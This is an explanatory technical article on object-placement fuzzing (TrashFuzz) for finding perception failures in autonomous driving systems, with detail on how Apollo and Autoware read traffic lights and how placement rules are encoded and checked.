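# Fuzzing object placement to find perception failures in autonomous driving

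## Driving systems, simulated scenarios and fuzzing

Object-placement fuzzing tests self-driving software in simulation. A program places everyday roadside objects along a virtual street, lets the software drive through it, and rearranges the objects until the software makes a serious mistake. *Are Existing Road Design Guidelines Suitable for Autonomous Vehicles?* (Sun, Poskitt and Sun, 2024) describes a layout that one such program, TrashFuzz, found. The street had a red traffic light and ordinary trash bins in positions that placement guidelines allow. Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, reported the light as green and drove through it. The bins had no stickers or unusual shapes, and the simulator's camera images looked normal.

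### From the sensors to the steering wheel

A roadside bin has no physical effect on a traffic light, so it can matter only through what the software computes from sensor data. That computation runs in stages.

*DriveFuzz* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2022) divides a driving system, the software that drives the vehicle, into four stages. Sensing collects raw data from cameras, radar, satellite positioning, motion sensors and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. Perception turns these data into objects with a type and a position, and into traffic-light states. The paper also includes prediction in this stage, meaning an estimate of where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will move next, though other engineers often treat it as a separate stage. Planning combines all this with a map, a destination and the traffic rules to choose a path. Control, which the paper calls actuation, converts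 the path into a steering angle and amounts of throttle and braking.

Each stage works on the output of the stage before it, so an early error can carry through to later stages. If perception places an obstacle farther away than it really is, the planner computes a path that would be safe at that distance, and the car hits the obstacle. If perception wrongly outputs green for a traffic light, the planner doesn't schedule a stop and control keeps the car moving. In both cases, planning and control work correctly but rely on a misperception, which is a perception output that differs from the true state of the scene. Misperceptions can also make a car too cautious. Sun and colleagues saw Apollo classify trash bins as pedestrians, which may cause a car to wait a long time for a bin to cross.

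The chain is also a loop, because each movement of the car changes what the sensors detect next. Kim and colleagues found one bug in which a wrong distance estimate disrupted the planner, and another in which a bad control command moved the car in a way that made perception fail on the next pass.

Some driving systems replace these stages with a single neural network that maps sensor data directly to driving commands. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who test driving systems; 80 worked on modular systems, which have the separate stages, and 20 on these end-to-end systems. A tester can watch an end-to-end system run a red light but has no separate traffic-light output to inspect, so misperceptions are much easier to establish in a modular system such as Apollo.

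### Apollo, Autoware and the simulators

Much of the academic work uses two open modular systems, Baidu's Apollo and the Autoware Foundation's Autoware. According to Kim and colleagues, both car manufacturers and universities use Autoware extensively. Baidu also runs a driverless taxi service, but Sun and colleagues tested the published Apollo software, version 7.0, and only in simulation.

A detailed simulator provides a virtual street, renders what the cameras would see and computes what the LiDAR would return. It sends both to the driving system and moves the virtual car according to the steering and braking commands it receives back. TrashFuzz uses LGSVL, a simulator built on the Unity game engine, which is convenient because Unity's online store offers thousands of ready-made bins, benches and hydrants. CARLA, an open-source alternative, was the most popular simulator among the people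 Liao and colleagues surveyed.

A fault found with one pairing of driving system and simulator may not exist in another, so the versions used matter when reading the results. Sun and colleagues chose Apollo 7.0 because it was the latest version that ran stably with LGSVL. For a smaller experiment, they paired an older Autoware release, Autoware.ai 1.14, with CARLA. Other groups have used different pairings, such as Autoware.Universe with the AWSIM simulator in *FuzzSense* (2025).

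The simulator executes a scenario, which is the full description of one test. In DriveFuzz, a scenario consists of a map, a start and a destination, other vehicles and pedestrians with their movements, the weather, and invisible puddles that make the road slippery. TrashFuzz varies the static objects beside the road. A simulation run is one execution of a scenario, and the ego vehicle is the vehicle that the driving system controls during the run.

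Every run produces a trace, a time-ordered record of the relevant variables, such as the ego vehicle's speed, at each time step. TrashFuzz builds the trace from the messages that Apollo's components exchange while driving. To check whether the car stayed below 100 km/h, a program reads the speed in each entry, and a drive that peaked at 90 km/h passes. Rules about traffic lights are checked the same way, but they need more variables and some logic about time.

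### Fuzzing, from line noise to street layouts

*An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) describes how fuzzing began. One of the three was working from home over a dial-up line when rain disturbed the connection and added spurious characters to his commands. The characters were no surprise, but they unexpectedly crashed a number of standard programs. The three then wrote fuzz, a program that produced streams of random characters, and fed its output to 88 utilities on various versions of Unix. Depending on the version, between about a quarter and a third of the programs they tried crashed or hung. They counted only crashes and hangs as failures, so a program that returned a wrong answer passed the test.

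Later fuzzers mostly start from chosen inputs rather than random noise. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) describes a procedure in which the tester first picks some seed inputs, typically valid ones. The fuzzer mutates a seed by making small changes to it, then runs the program on the result. If the run shows interesting behaviour, the fuzzer keeps the mutated input for further mutation. It repeats this until it reaches a goal or runs out of time. The information from each run that guides the choice of the next input is called feedback. A separate component, the oracle, decides whether a run counts as a failure. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines the oracle as a program that determines whether an execution violates a given policy, and the easiest policy to check is "do not crash".

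Each of these parts has a counterpart in testing a driving system. TrashFuzz starts from a random layout of objects and mutates it by changing one object at a time. Each execution is a simulation run, and the feedback is a number measuring how close the drive came to breaking a traffic law. The oracle checks the trace against traffic laws written as formulas, because a driving system can run a red light without its software crashing.

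TrashFuzz departs from the textbook definition of fuzzing in one respect. Manès and colleagues define fuzzing as running a program on inputs from a space that reaches beyond what the program should expect, whereas TrashFuzz uses only layouts that the guidelines permit and that a car ought to be able to handle. Such a layout may still be unexpected in the narrower sense that it is unlike anything in the data Baidu used to train Apollo's neural networks.

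An oracle for driving is also harder to get right than one for software crashes. DriveFuzz has oracles for collisions, traffic infractions and vehicles that stop moving. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) used it as a baseline and recorded 1,000 executions, of which 169 triggered at least one oracle. Auditors manually checked those 169 and found 13 whose labels differed from DriveFuzz's records. They marked another 19 as uncertain, bringing the total to close to a fifth of the apparent failures. Even a correct label such as "ran a red light" describes only a symptom, and the fault could lie in perception, planning or somewhere else.

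### When one test takes minutes

A Unix utility processes a short random input almost instantly, so a fuzzer can try a great many inputs that reveal nothing. Driving simulation is slower, and Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) report in *SimFusion* that detailed simulators needed from tens of seconds to several minutes per scenario in their experiments. Sun and colleagues limited each of their searches to 620 runs, which would take a little over ten hours at an assumed minute per run.

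Testing every possible layout is infeasible. Sun and colleagues give an example in which ten permitted places can each hold one of ten kinds of object. This allows ten billion layouts, which would take about 19,000 years to simulate at the same assumed pace.

In experiments by Sorokin and colleagues, simplified simulators ran a test between 1.8 and 4 times faster than detailed ones, partly because they leave out the sensors. Such a simulator typically gives the driving system the true positions of the obstacles and, in one of their set-ups, the true state of the traffic lights, instead of rendering a camera image. This may be acceptable for testing how a car brakes or merges, but not for placement fuzzing, which tests whether objects such as bins cause the system to misread camera images.

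The remaining option is to get more out of each compute-intensive run. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) presents a tool, Foresee, that finds the parts of a simulation in which the car nearly failed and varies the situation only there. More commonly, testers use a graded score rather than only a pass-or-fail verdict. Sorokin and colleagues separate the two. Their oracle returns a yes or no, while a fitness value, such as the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and other road users, measures how close a passing run came to failure. Kim and colleagues score the quality of the driving and penalize signs of recklessness, such as accelerating too hard. Such scores let testers use even a run without failures to choose the next one.

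Simulated tests can also be hard to repeat because a driving system needs a lot of computing power. If the computer falls behind, the system's outputs arrive late and the car may behave differently in an identical street. Sun and colleagues ran Apollo and the simulator on separate machines and repeated each problem they found at least three times. They concede that the test environment may still have influenced the results.

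### How much the tester can see

Fuzzers differ in how much information they use about the program under test. A black-box fuzzer uses only its inputs and outputs. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's internals, which for a neural network would be its weights and gradients. A grey-box fuzzer collects partial information about the internals, such as which code branches a run took. More information can make the search more effective, but collecting it takes time, and outsiders often cannot get it. About 90% of Liao and colleagues' respondents who tested whole modular systems used black-box methods.

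Sun and colleagues describe TrashFuzz as black-box. It needs no source code or knowledge of the neural networks, but it does read the outputs of perception and data from the vehicle's chassis. The label is accurate if the system under test is perception alone. If it is the entire driving system, the perception outputs are internal signals, and TrashFuzz might be grey-box under a stricter classification. DriveFuzz is black-box in either case because it monitors only the physical state of the vehicle. Manès and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is not always clear. The label matters little, but because TrashFuzz needs perception outputs, a tester could not use it unchanged on a sealed commercial car.

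### Testing perception alone or the whole drive

The other big choice for testers is how much of the driving system to run. In an open-loop test, they feed stored images to a perception model and compare its predictions with the correct labels, and the predictions don't affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, the whole driving system controls a vehicle in simulation, and each decision changes what the sensors register next. Liao and colleagues use the related terms offline and online testing. Of their respondents, 55% did offline testing and 74% did online testing, with some doing both.

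Open-loop tests take little computing time, and when one fails, perception is certainly at fault. However, they reveal little about how the error would affect driving. A single wrong frame among many correct ones may never affect the car, whereas an error that persists while the car approaches a junction probably will. Sun and colleagues report that the misclassified objects in their runs stayed misclassified for a significant time, which only a continuous drive can reveal. Kim and colleagues argue for closed-loop testing because a perception bug that looks harmless in isolation can still cause the planner to misbehave. Closed-loop tests take more computing time, and the causes of their failures are harder to identify.

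Yang Sun, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, of Singapore Management University, released TrashFuzz as a preprint in September 2024. Sun, Wang and Poskitt (2026), again with Jun Sun, presented it in *Natural Adversaries* at ICST, a software-testing conference, in Daejeon, South Korea, on 19 May 2026. They started from the premise that the guidelines for placing bins and trees were designed for human eyesight. They asked, first, whether objects that follow those guidelines and look natural to people can deceive a driving system's perception, and second, whether such a deception can lead to real danger, such as a collision or a broken traffic law. An open-loop test could have answered the first question, but the second requires the whole chain from camera to brake, so they ran Apollo in closed loop, where it broke 15 of 24 traffic laws. They tested only the first question on Autoware, by putting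 objects at random places along the car's path in CARLA and recording what its perception identified them as.

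## How a driving system reads a traffic light and how it can get the colour wrong

A driving system can locate a parked car with a camera, LiDAR or radar, but only a camera can detect the colour of an ordinary traffic light. *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*, a paper from Google, makes this point and describes how to map the position of every light in advance so that the software can search the right part of the camera image. The Google team mapped more than four thousand lights and used the method on thousands of drives through intersections.

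Baidu's Apollo also relies on such a map. Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception* documents the procedure for version 2.0, and other sources cover parts of versions 3.5, 5.0 and 6.0. Sun and colleagues tested version 7.0, which mistook a red light for green in their experiments and may use different lenses and thresholds. For each light, Apollo outputs red, yellow, green, black or unknown. Black means that the light is off or its colour is uncertain. Unknown means that the software could not find the light in the image.

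| Step | Input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projection | Map, vehicle position, camera calibration | Expected box for each light in each camera's image |
| Camera selection | Expected boxes | One image to process |
| Region of interest | Expected box | A larger rectangle around it |
| Detection | The image inside that rectangle | Candidate boxes |
| Matching | Candidate boxes and expected boxes | One candidate for each mapped light |
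| Colour recognition | Matched boxes | A colour, or black if uncertain |
| Correction over time | The new colour and earlier ones | The colour that the planner receives |

### From the map to a region of the image

Apollo repeatedly queries its map for lights ahead of the car. For each light, the map stores an identifier and the 3D coordinates of its four corners. Apollo uses the car's position and the calibration of its cameras to calculate where those corners should appear in each image. In the simplest camera model, a point X metres to the side of the camera's axis and Z metres ahead appears f × X / Z pixels to the side of the image's centre, where f is the focal length in pixels.

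This calculation doesn't use the image, so a bin or a tree cannot affect it directly, but a wrong position, poor calibration or an outdated map can. *aUToLights* (2023), which describes a system with several cameras, considers a map that still contains a light that is no longer there. No detection matches that entry, and the system doesn't track it.

Apollo also chooses its camera by geometry alone. Apollo 2.0 has a 25 mm telephoto lens, which makes distant lights large and easy to detect, and a 6 mm wide-angle lens for lights outside the telephoto view. It uses the image from the longest lens that has all the lights in view. The documentation for Apollo 3.5 lists lenses of 6 and 12 mm instead. Because the choice ignores what the images contain, Apollo won't switch cameras when a tree hides the light in the chosen image.

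The expected box can lie well away from the real light, and Apollo's documentation includes a photograph with a large offset. Apollo therefore searches a larger rectangle, the region of interest. *TLD-READY* (2024) treats this as a weakness, because inexact calibration, positions and maps make the projection unreliable and force the region to be large. The method also needs maps that include the mounting heights of the lights, and such maps are scarce.

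In Apollo 6.0, the default region is 2.5 times the size of the expected box, but at least 270 pixels across. A distant light 20 pixels tall therefore gets a region more than 13 times its height. The extra area allows for errors in position, but it can also include other lights and nearby objects. This is the first step at which roadside objects can affect the result.

On a level road, anything shorter than the camera's mounting height appears below the horizon, and a traffic light appears above it. An ordinary bin therefore cannot cover the light, but a tree can. A bin is more likely to share the region with a distant light, because the light appears closer to the horizon. From a camera 1.5 metres up, a light 5 metres up is about eight degrees above the horizon at 25 metres, but only about two degrees at 100 metres. Whether the bin and the light share the region in a particular layout depends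 on the lens and the image resolution.

### Finding boxes and choosing among them

A neural network searches the region and draws a box around everything it classifies as a traffic light. It can miss the real light, perhaps because a branch covers it, or draw a box around something else. If it finds nothing, Apollo 2.0 marks the light as unknown. In tests by Tang, Shen and Chen on version 5.0, an unknown light made the planner stop the car, so a missed light is usually a nuisance rather than a danger.

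The network may also return more boxes than there are lights on the map. Apollo 2.0 then chooses among them by the detection score and by the position and shape of the expected box. *Fooling Perception via Location* (Tang, Shen and Chen, 2021), a workshop paper, describes a simpler rule for version 5.0, which takes the box closest to the expected one. The system in *Video-based Traffic Light Recognition by Rockchip RV1126 for Autonomous Driving* (Fan, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule but considers only boxes whose centres lie within a set distance.

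Matching each light separately to its nearest box can go wrong where several lights hang together. Suppose light A is 10 pixels from box 1 and 12 from box 2, while light B is 11 pixels from box 1 and 30 from box 2. Both lights would get box 1. The system in *aUToLights* instead uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, to find the best one-to-one pairing. On distance alone, it would match A to box 2 and B to box 1, because the total of 23 pixels is less than the 40 of the other pairing. In *TLR replicate*, Yang and Yang (2024) reimplement Apollo's recogniser, and their version also outputs a list of pairs, each linking an expected box to a detection. They note that Apollo discards the detections it classifies as invalid.

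After a wrong match, the colour network may report the wrong colour because it correctly reads a different light. A roadside object could cause a wrong match by hiding the correct light, so that another light in the region becomes the best remaining candidate, or by causing the detector to produce a false box closer to the expected position than the real light is. The documented design allows both, but a tester would need the list of boxes from a failed run to show that either had happened.

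### Recognizing the colour and remembering it

A second network gives each matched box four probabilities, for black, red, yellow and green. Apollo accepts the most probable class only if its probability is above a threshold, and otherwise outputs black. The documentation doesn't give the threshold. If it were 0.5, a box with 0.45 for green and 0.40 for red would come out as black. To produce a false green at this step, an object has to make the network give green a probability above the threshold, which is harder than making it unsure.

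The last step, which Apollo calls the Reviser, compares the result with earlier ones. It saves a definite red or green and passes it on immediately. If the new result is black or unknown, the Reviser outputs the saved colour instead, provided that colour had been certain for a period of time. Because yellow comes after green and before red, the Reviser also treats any yellow that follows a red as red until a green appears.

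These rules filter out flicker and correct an impossible yellow, but a false green takes effect at once, with no second image to confirm it. Uncertain results might then prolong the false green until the next definite red replaces it. It can last for the whole approach only if the system repeatedly misreads the light or gets a long run of uncertain results.

The memory can also produce a wrong colour when both networks work correctly. For example, a car approaches a green light, a tree hides the light, and the light then changes to red. If the Reviser still supplies the saved green, the planner gets no signal to stop. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 14 metres each second that the old colour persists. The Apollo 2.0 documentation is unclear about whether this can happen. According to one passage, Apollo skips both the colour network and the Reviser if the detector finds no light, so the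 saved green would not be used. According to another, the Reviser replaces unknown results with the saved colour, which would keep the old green.

The Baidu patent *Method for Recognizing Traffic Light, Device, and Vehicle* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that gives a covered light its last known state, so that an obstruction doesn't leave the car without a reading. The patent doesn't prove that Apollo uses this method. It also describes a safeguard that matters for roadside objects. Many junctions have several lights for the same movement, such as driving straight ahead, and the method combines their states into one. Red, green and yellow rank equally, a light that is off ranks lower, and a covered light ranks lowest. The method chooses the highest-ranking state, or the most common one if several rank equally. If there is a tie, it treats the result as uncertain and uses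 the previous state.

Suppose two lights for driving straight ahead are both red and the software misreads one as green. The vote is tied, so the patent's method keeps the earlier red. With a single light, the software would accept the same misreading, because the method doesn't correct a definite red or green. If Apollo 7.0 works like this, a layout that fools it at a junction with one light might not fool it at a junction with two, so the number of lights in the simulated street matters to the test.

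### How Autoware differs

Autoware also starts from a map. In an archived design from TIER IV's *Detection*, the map gives a rough region and a fine detector narrows it to the light itself. TIER IV, a Japanese company, notes that calibration error sometimes affects methods that use only the map, and that the fine detector can compensate for minor errors. In the newer Autoware package, the fine detector is a neural network called YOLOX-s, trained further on about 17,000 images of Japanese lights. When it finds no light, it sets the region's position and size to zero.

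Autoware can identify a light's colour with either of two neural networks or with a simpler rule based on hue, saturation and brightness. The better network for vehicle signals reached 99.81% accuracy on 10,000 test images, or 19 errors. That is a good result for single images of Japanese lights, but it gives little indication of how the network performs on rendered streets or on layouts that a search program has chosen because they cause errors.

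According to the documentation of the Autoware traffic-light module, Autoware's planner also treats traffic-light results as too old after a set time, and it waits briefly so that a flickering colour doesn't switch the stop decision on and off. None of these protections help if a light's map entry lacks the right label. The software skips such a light, so the camera doesn't detect it, according to Autoware's *category traffic light*. Placing a bin in the scene can't cause this error, but a tester who builds a street by hand could easily introduce it.

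### The right colour from the wrong light

Tang and colleagues showed that a driving system can report a false green even when both of its neural networks work correctly. They ran Apollo 5.0 in the LGSVL simulator on a two-lane road with two junctions, and set the first light to red and the second to green. In undisturbed runs, Apollo always read the first light correctly and stopped. They then falsified the GPS position that Apollo received, shifting it sideways as the car neared the first junction. Apollo used the false position to calculate the region of interest, so the region moved off the red light. With some shifts, the region covered the green light at the next junction instead. Apollo read that light correctly and drove the car through the red.

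A sideways error is more effective than an equal error along the road because, under the camera formula, it shifts the light's expected direction more. For a light 4 metres to the side and 26 metres ahead, a sideways error of 3 metres can shift that direction by about six degrees, while the same error along the road shifts it by only about one degree.

Tang and colleagues repeated each setting five times, because message delays make the runs vary. With a shift of 3 metres, the attack worked best if it began 24 to 28 metres from the light. At 22 metres Apollo had already decided to stop, and from farther away the car could leave the road before it reached the junction, because the controller kept steering against the false offset. They then fixed the starting distance at 26 metres and varied the shift:

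- Up to 2 metres, the red light stayed in the region and the attack failed.
- From 3 to 4.5 metres, the car ran the red light in at least 80% of runs, and at exactly 3 metres in all of them.
- Above 4.5 metres, the region contained neither light and the car stopped.

In a second scenario the first light was green, and a shift of 5 metres made the car stop for it every time.

Each "100%" here means five runs out of five, on one map with one driving system. The experiment took the vehicle's position from GPS alone, whereas Apollo by default combines GPS with LiDAR. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this and cite earlier work that shifted such a combined position by up to 10 metres. They fed the false positions to Apollo through a software module rather than by radio.

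Roadside objects reflect LiDAR beams, so changing them might disturb a position estimate that relies on LiDAR, though Tang and colleagues didn't test this. The objects don't alter GPS signals. Tang and colleagues' result suggests that when Apollo reports green for a red light, a tester should first check where the region of interest was, because the colour network may have read a real green light farther down the road.

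Software can also find the right traffic light but misread its colour, as Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Rolling Colors* by shining lasers at cameras. They tested five cameras and two recognition systems. Their highest average success rate was 30% for turning a red light into green and 86.25% for turning green into red, so the more dangerous error was harder to cause. The interference worked over consecutive images, on a moving vehicle more than 40 metres away. These percentages don't carry over to roadside objects such as bins, which don't emit laser light.

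### Late and skipped images

A crowded street gives a driving system more objects to detect and track, so bins might affect how it reads the traffic light simply by keeping the computer busy. Apollo's documentation cites limited computing resources as a reason not to search every image for lights. The software also abandons an image if it cannot find a stored record from the same camera at nearly the same time, and by default the traffic-light component in Apollo 6.0 processes at most eight images per second.

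Fan and colleagues measured recognition speed directly on a small vision chip for vehicles. They argue that two-stage designs, which find the lights and then classify them, are slow because the second network has to wait for the first. Their single-stage network processes 25 images per second, with a delay of at most 40 milliseconds. These figures compare recognition methods on one chip, using different software and hardware from Apollo's. They don't measure how the delay grows with the number of objects beside the road.

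The rest is conjecture about Apollo. If obstacle detection and traffic-light recognition compete for the same processor, more objects could delay colour recognition or cause Apollo to skip images, so the planner would act on an older result. That would be dangerous just after a light changes from green to red. A delay cannot explain a false green at a light that was red throughout the approach, because an older reading would also be red. In that case, overload could at most contribute indirectly, for example by delaying the position estimate and so misplacing the image region where Apollo searches for the light.

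Skipped images would also make flashing lights harder to recognize. Li and colleagues treat a light as flashing normally if it stays dark for 450 to 550 milliseconds at a time, and as faulty if it stays dark longer. They suggest at least six images per second, a rate at which a half-second dark phase spans about three images. At two per second, it might appear in only one.

A tester can check for overload by comparing the timestamps of the camera images with those of the traffic-light messages. If the delays are the same in runs with and without the bins, overload is unlikely to be the cause.

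### Misread and ignored lights on real roads

The clearest road case involved no violation. Futurism's *Watch Tesla Autopilot Get Bamboozled by a Truck Hauling Traffic Lights* (2021) describes a Tesla Model 3 travelling at over 80 miles per hour on a highway behind a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights. The car's display showed an endless stream of traffic lights flying towards it, but the car didn't brake as it would for a red light. The display places the error in perception, because the software correctly identified the objects as traffic lights but treated them as signals standing on the road. A system like Apollo would probably have ignored them, because it searches for lights only where its map contains one.

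When a car has run a red light on the road, it is much harder to tell whether perception was at fault. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software. The agency had six reports of Teslas that entered an intersection against a red light with FSD engaged and then crashed, and four of the crashes caused injuries (Carrier Management, 2025). A driver in Houston had complained in 2024 that FSD "is not recognizing traffic signals". If the driver was right, that would be a perception failure, but a car that detects a red light and wrongly decides to proceed would look the same to the driver.

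NHTSA's count later rose from about 50 to 80, with 62 complaints from drivers, 14 reports from Tesla and four from the media, according to EVMagz. The investigation also covers cars that crossed into opposing lanes, Electrek notes, so not all of these are red-light cases. The agency is asking whether FSD can "accurately detect and appropriately respond to" signals, signs and lane markings, so the fault could be in perception, planning or both. Several of the original cases happened at a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland. This suggests that something about the intersection matters, such as the position of its lights or what stands around them, but its road layout could also have triggered a planning error.

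A separate NHTSA investigation of FSD is more directly about perception, though it concerns reduced visibility rather than traffic lights. NHTSA has upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which often comes before a recall decision. CarPro's *Feds Upgrade Probe Of Tesla Self-Driving System* (2026) reported the upgrade in March 2026 and put the number of vehicles at about 3.2 million.

In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because they could pass school buses displaying flashing red lights or extended stop arms. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA has since opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the software update worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated the whole fleet, although the company says it has received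 no citations since March 2026. A car with the defect can slow or stop before passing the bus, so its perception system presumably detected something, and the fault may lie in the decision to move off again. NHTSA has not yet determined the cause.

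## Describing a roadside scene as numbers and keeping it realistic

To rearrange a street, a search program needs a description it can edit. TrashFuzz uses a table with four columns of numbers and one row for each object it adds. The "forward" and "right" columns give the object's position relative to the ego vehicle's starting point, "rotation" gives its angle, and "type" gives its number in a library of 3D models. An object at forward 10 and right −2 is ahead of the car and slightly to its left.

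Sun and colleagues give this example with five objects, in which the distances are presumably in metres:

| Object | Forward | Right | Rotation | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25.04 | 2.63 | 25.78° | Bench |
| 2 | 49.45 | 6.23 | 9.21° | Big trash bin |
| 3 | 60.55 | 4.14 | 91.98° | Yellow trash bin |
| 4 | 57.85 | 7.98 | 49.89° | Red trash bin |
| 5 | 18.95 | −9.83 | 290.48° | Green trash bin |

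Twenty numbers therefore describe everything the program has added to the street. The yellow and red bins are 2.70 metres apart along the car's starting direction and 3.84 metres apart across it, or 4.7 metres in a straight line. The scenario also includes the drive's start and destination. The road, lamp posts and traffic lights come from the simulator's map.

The table has no column for height, because every object has to stand on the ground. It has none for size or colour either, so a yellow bin and a red bin are separate types. The type numbers are only labels, so types 4 and 5 aren't necessarily more alike than types 4 and 12. Similarly, rotations of 359° and 1° are almost the same angle but far apart as numbers. These mismatches don't matter when the program places an object, but they can distort the result when it divides by a change in the encoding to choose its next mutation.

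The earlier figure of ten billion (10^10) layouts comes from a much coarser description, with ten permitted places and ten kinds of object. If a place can also be empty, each has 11 options, which gives about 26 billion layouts. Allowing each object four orientations multiplies the original count by about a million. In the actual encoding, positions and angles vary almost continuously, so the true number is far larger.

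### The object library

The objects come from Unity's online store, where anyone can contribute 3D models. Sun and colleagues collected free models of bins, benches, trees, hydrants and trash bags, and published the collection so other testers could load it into LGSVL.

The paper lists 15 of the objects tested with Apollo and divides them into two classes. The eight movable objects are four coloured bins, a big bin, a shopping cart, a warning stand and a trash bag. The seven with fixed positions are two benches, a bus stop pole, a hydrant and three trees. Some placement rules apply only to fixed objects.

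Using ready-made object models keeps the search from inventing a strange shape that happens to confuse a neural network, but the models may not match the objects on a particular street. A driving system may react to the proportions and surface that a designer gave a bin, as well as to where the bin stands.

### Twelve placement rules

Without further limits, the program could put a bench in the middle of a lane. Sun and colleagues therefore translated written guidelines into twelve formulas that every layout must satisfy.

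| Rules | Objects | Main requirements | Source named in the paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 | Fixed objects | Off the road; more than 0.6 m from a road with two or more lanes; more than 10 m from a one-lane road | *Code of Practice for Works on Public Streets*, Singapore's Land Transport Authority |
| 4–8 | Trees | 1 to 2.5 m from drains and the corners of access points, depending on the tree; 2 to 2.5 m from fixed objects such as manholes and traffic lights; 3 m from lamp posts and footpath crossings | *Guidelines on Greenery Provision and Tree Conservation*, Singapore's National Parks Board |
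| 9–12 | Bins | Clear of roads and footpaths; at least 0.5 m from each other and from other objects; wheels and handles away from the road; nothing between the bin and the road | Guidelines of the waste companies Homewood Disposal, Kimble and Granger (for rules 9–11) |

The ten-metre rule removes most fixed objects from the edge of a one-lane road, so a search there has to rely mainly on movable ones. The bench in the example above is only 2.63 metres to the right of the car's starting line, which would break the rule on a straight one-lane road, so the example must belong to a wider road.

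The tree rules are the most detailed, but they restrict distances and don't account for what a driver can see. A large tree must be at least 2.5 metres from a traffic light. It could meet that rule by standing three metres in front of the light, on the side the car approaches from, and its branches could still hide the light from the camera. As the previous section explained, a hidden light can lead to an unknown reading or, possibly, an outdated one.

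### Discarding layouts that break a rule

TrashFuzz changes an object at random, then checks the new layout against the twelve formulas and physical requirements such as contact with the ground before simulating it. It discards any layout that fails a check.

To measure how restrictive the rules are, Sun and colleagues generated 10,000 random layouts for each number of objects from one to seven. They scattered the objects over an area of 150 by 60 metres in front of the car and counted the layouts that satisfied every rule. The first row of figures below is theirs, and the other two are calculated from it.

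| Number of objects | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid random layouts | 56.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% | 10.1% | 5.8% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| 56% multiplied by itself once per object | 56.0% | 31.4% | 17.6% | 9.8% | 5.5% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| Average draws per valid layout | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 9.9 | 17 | 32 | 62 |

The first two rows of percentages are nearly identical. Each object seems to have a 56% chance of being acceptable, almost regardless of where the others are. So in practice, the rules mostly determine where on the map each object can go, and hardly restrict where objects are placed relative to one another.

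The last row shows how many complete layouts plain rejection sampling must draw at random, on average, to get a valid one. With seven objects, it takes about 62 draws. This is practical if the tester checks the rules before simulating, because a draw requires only some geometry, whereas a simulation run takes about a minute. If the tester simulated every layout first and checked afterwards, 620 runs would yield only about ten valid layouts.

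The program can also draw a layout with fewer placements if it places one object at a time and redraws only that object when it breaks a rule. This takes about 1.8 attempts per object, or 12.5 for all seven, whereas redrawing complete layouts takes 62 draws of seven objects each, more than 430 placements. Similarly, if the program moves one object in a valid layout to a random position within the same area, a little over half of the changes should pass. Sun and colleagues don't report how many mutations TrashFuzz discarded.

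All of TrashFuzz's layouts satisfied the rules, regardless of the number of objects. This confirms that the filter works, but it isn't independent evidence that the layouts are realistic, because the same formulas were used to select and evaluate them. The 1.6% also depends on the map and the area chosen. Random positions within a 60-metre width include the road, so sampling only the verges would probably produce a much higher share of valid layouts.

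### Where the formulas depart from their wording

Sun and colleagues describe the translation from guidelines to formulas as relatively direct, but several formulas permit more than the written rules do, or permit different things.

Rule 12 is meant to ensure that no object lies between a bin and the road. Its formula requires the distance from the bin to the object, plus the distance from the object to the road, to be greater than the distance from the bin to the road. For points, this is almost always true, because by the triangle inequality the two sides are equal only if the object lies exactly on the straight line between the bin and the road, and otherwise the sum is greater.

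Suppose a bin stands 3 metres from the road, with a bench directly in front of it, 1 metre from the road. The bench is 2 metres from the bin, so its distances from the road and the bin add up to exactly 3 metres, and the layout fails. If the bench moves 10 centimetres sideways, it still blocks the bin, but the distance between them grows to about 2.002 metres. The sum is then greater than 3 metres, so the layout passes.

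The validity test results are consistent with this reading, since rule 12 had a pass rate of 100% for every number of objects. The formula would work better if the program measured distances between the surfaces of objects, because a bench half a metre deep would then shorten the detour by half a metre and the rule would detect it. But then at least a few of the 10,000 random layouts with seven objects would probably have failed.

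The pass rate for rule 10, which keeps bins half a metre from other objects, also suggests that the program measures between centres. The reported rate is 99.95%, or five failures in 10,000 layouts. If a third of the randomly placed objects are bins, about ten in 10,000 seven-object layouts should break the rule by chance when distances are measured between centres, and about forty when they are measured between the surfaces of objects half a metre wide. If the program does measure between centres, two bins more than half a metre wide could satisfy rule 10 while touching, unless one of the physical checks prevents it.

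Half a metre is also less than the companies ask for. Homewood Disposal's *How to Place Your Cart at the Curb* recommends about two feet, or 0.61 metres, between carts, and Kimble's *Cart Placement Guide* sets a minimum of two to three feet. The City of Crete's *How to place your cart at the curb*, a US municipal guide that shares much of its text with Homewood's, also gives two feet and includes the list of objects in rule 10, from mailboxes and walls to lamp posts and utility boxes. Half a metre is only about eleven centimetres short of two feet, but the difference makes the rule looser where bins stand close together, and Apollo sometimes merged neighbouring bins into a single object.

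Under Rule 9, bins should not block roads or footpaths. Its formula requires a bin to be off the road and off the footpath, and requires the footpath to be more than 1.5 metres wider than the bin. The width condition makes little sense for a bin that isn't on the footpath, because it rules out a bin that blocks nobody on the grass beside a narrow path. Joining the two footpath conditions with "or" would match the rule's wording better, because a bin could then stand on a footpath wide enough for people to pass. The printed formula excludes some realistic layouts from the search but doesn't let in unrealistic ones.

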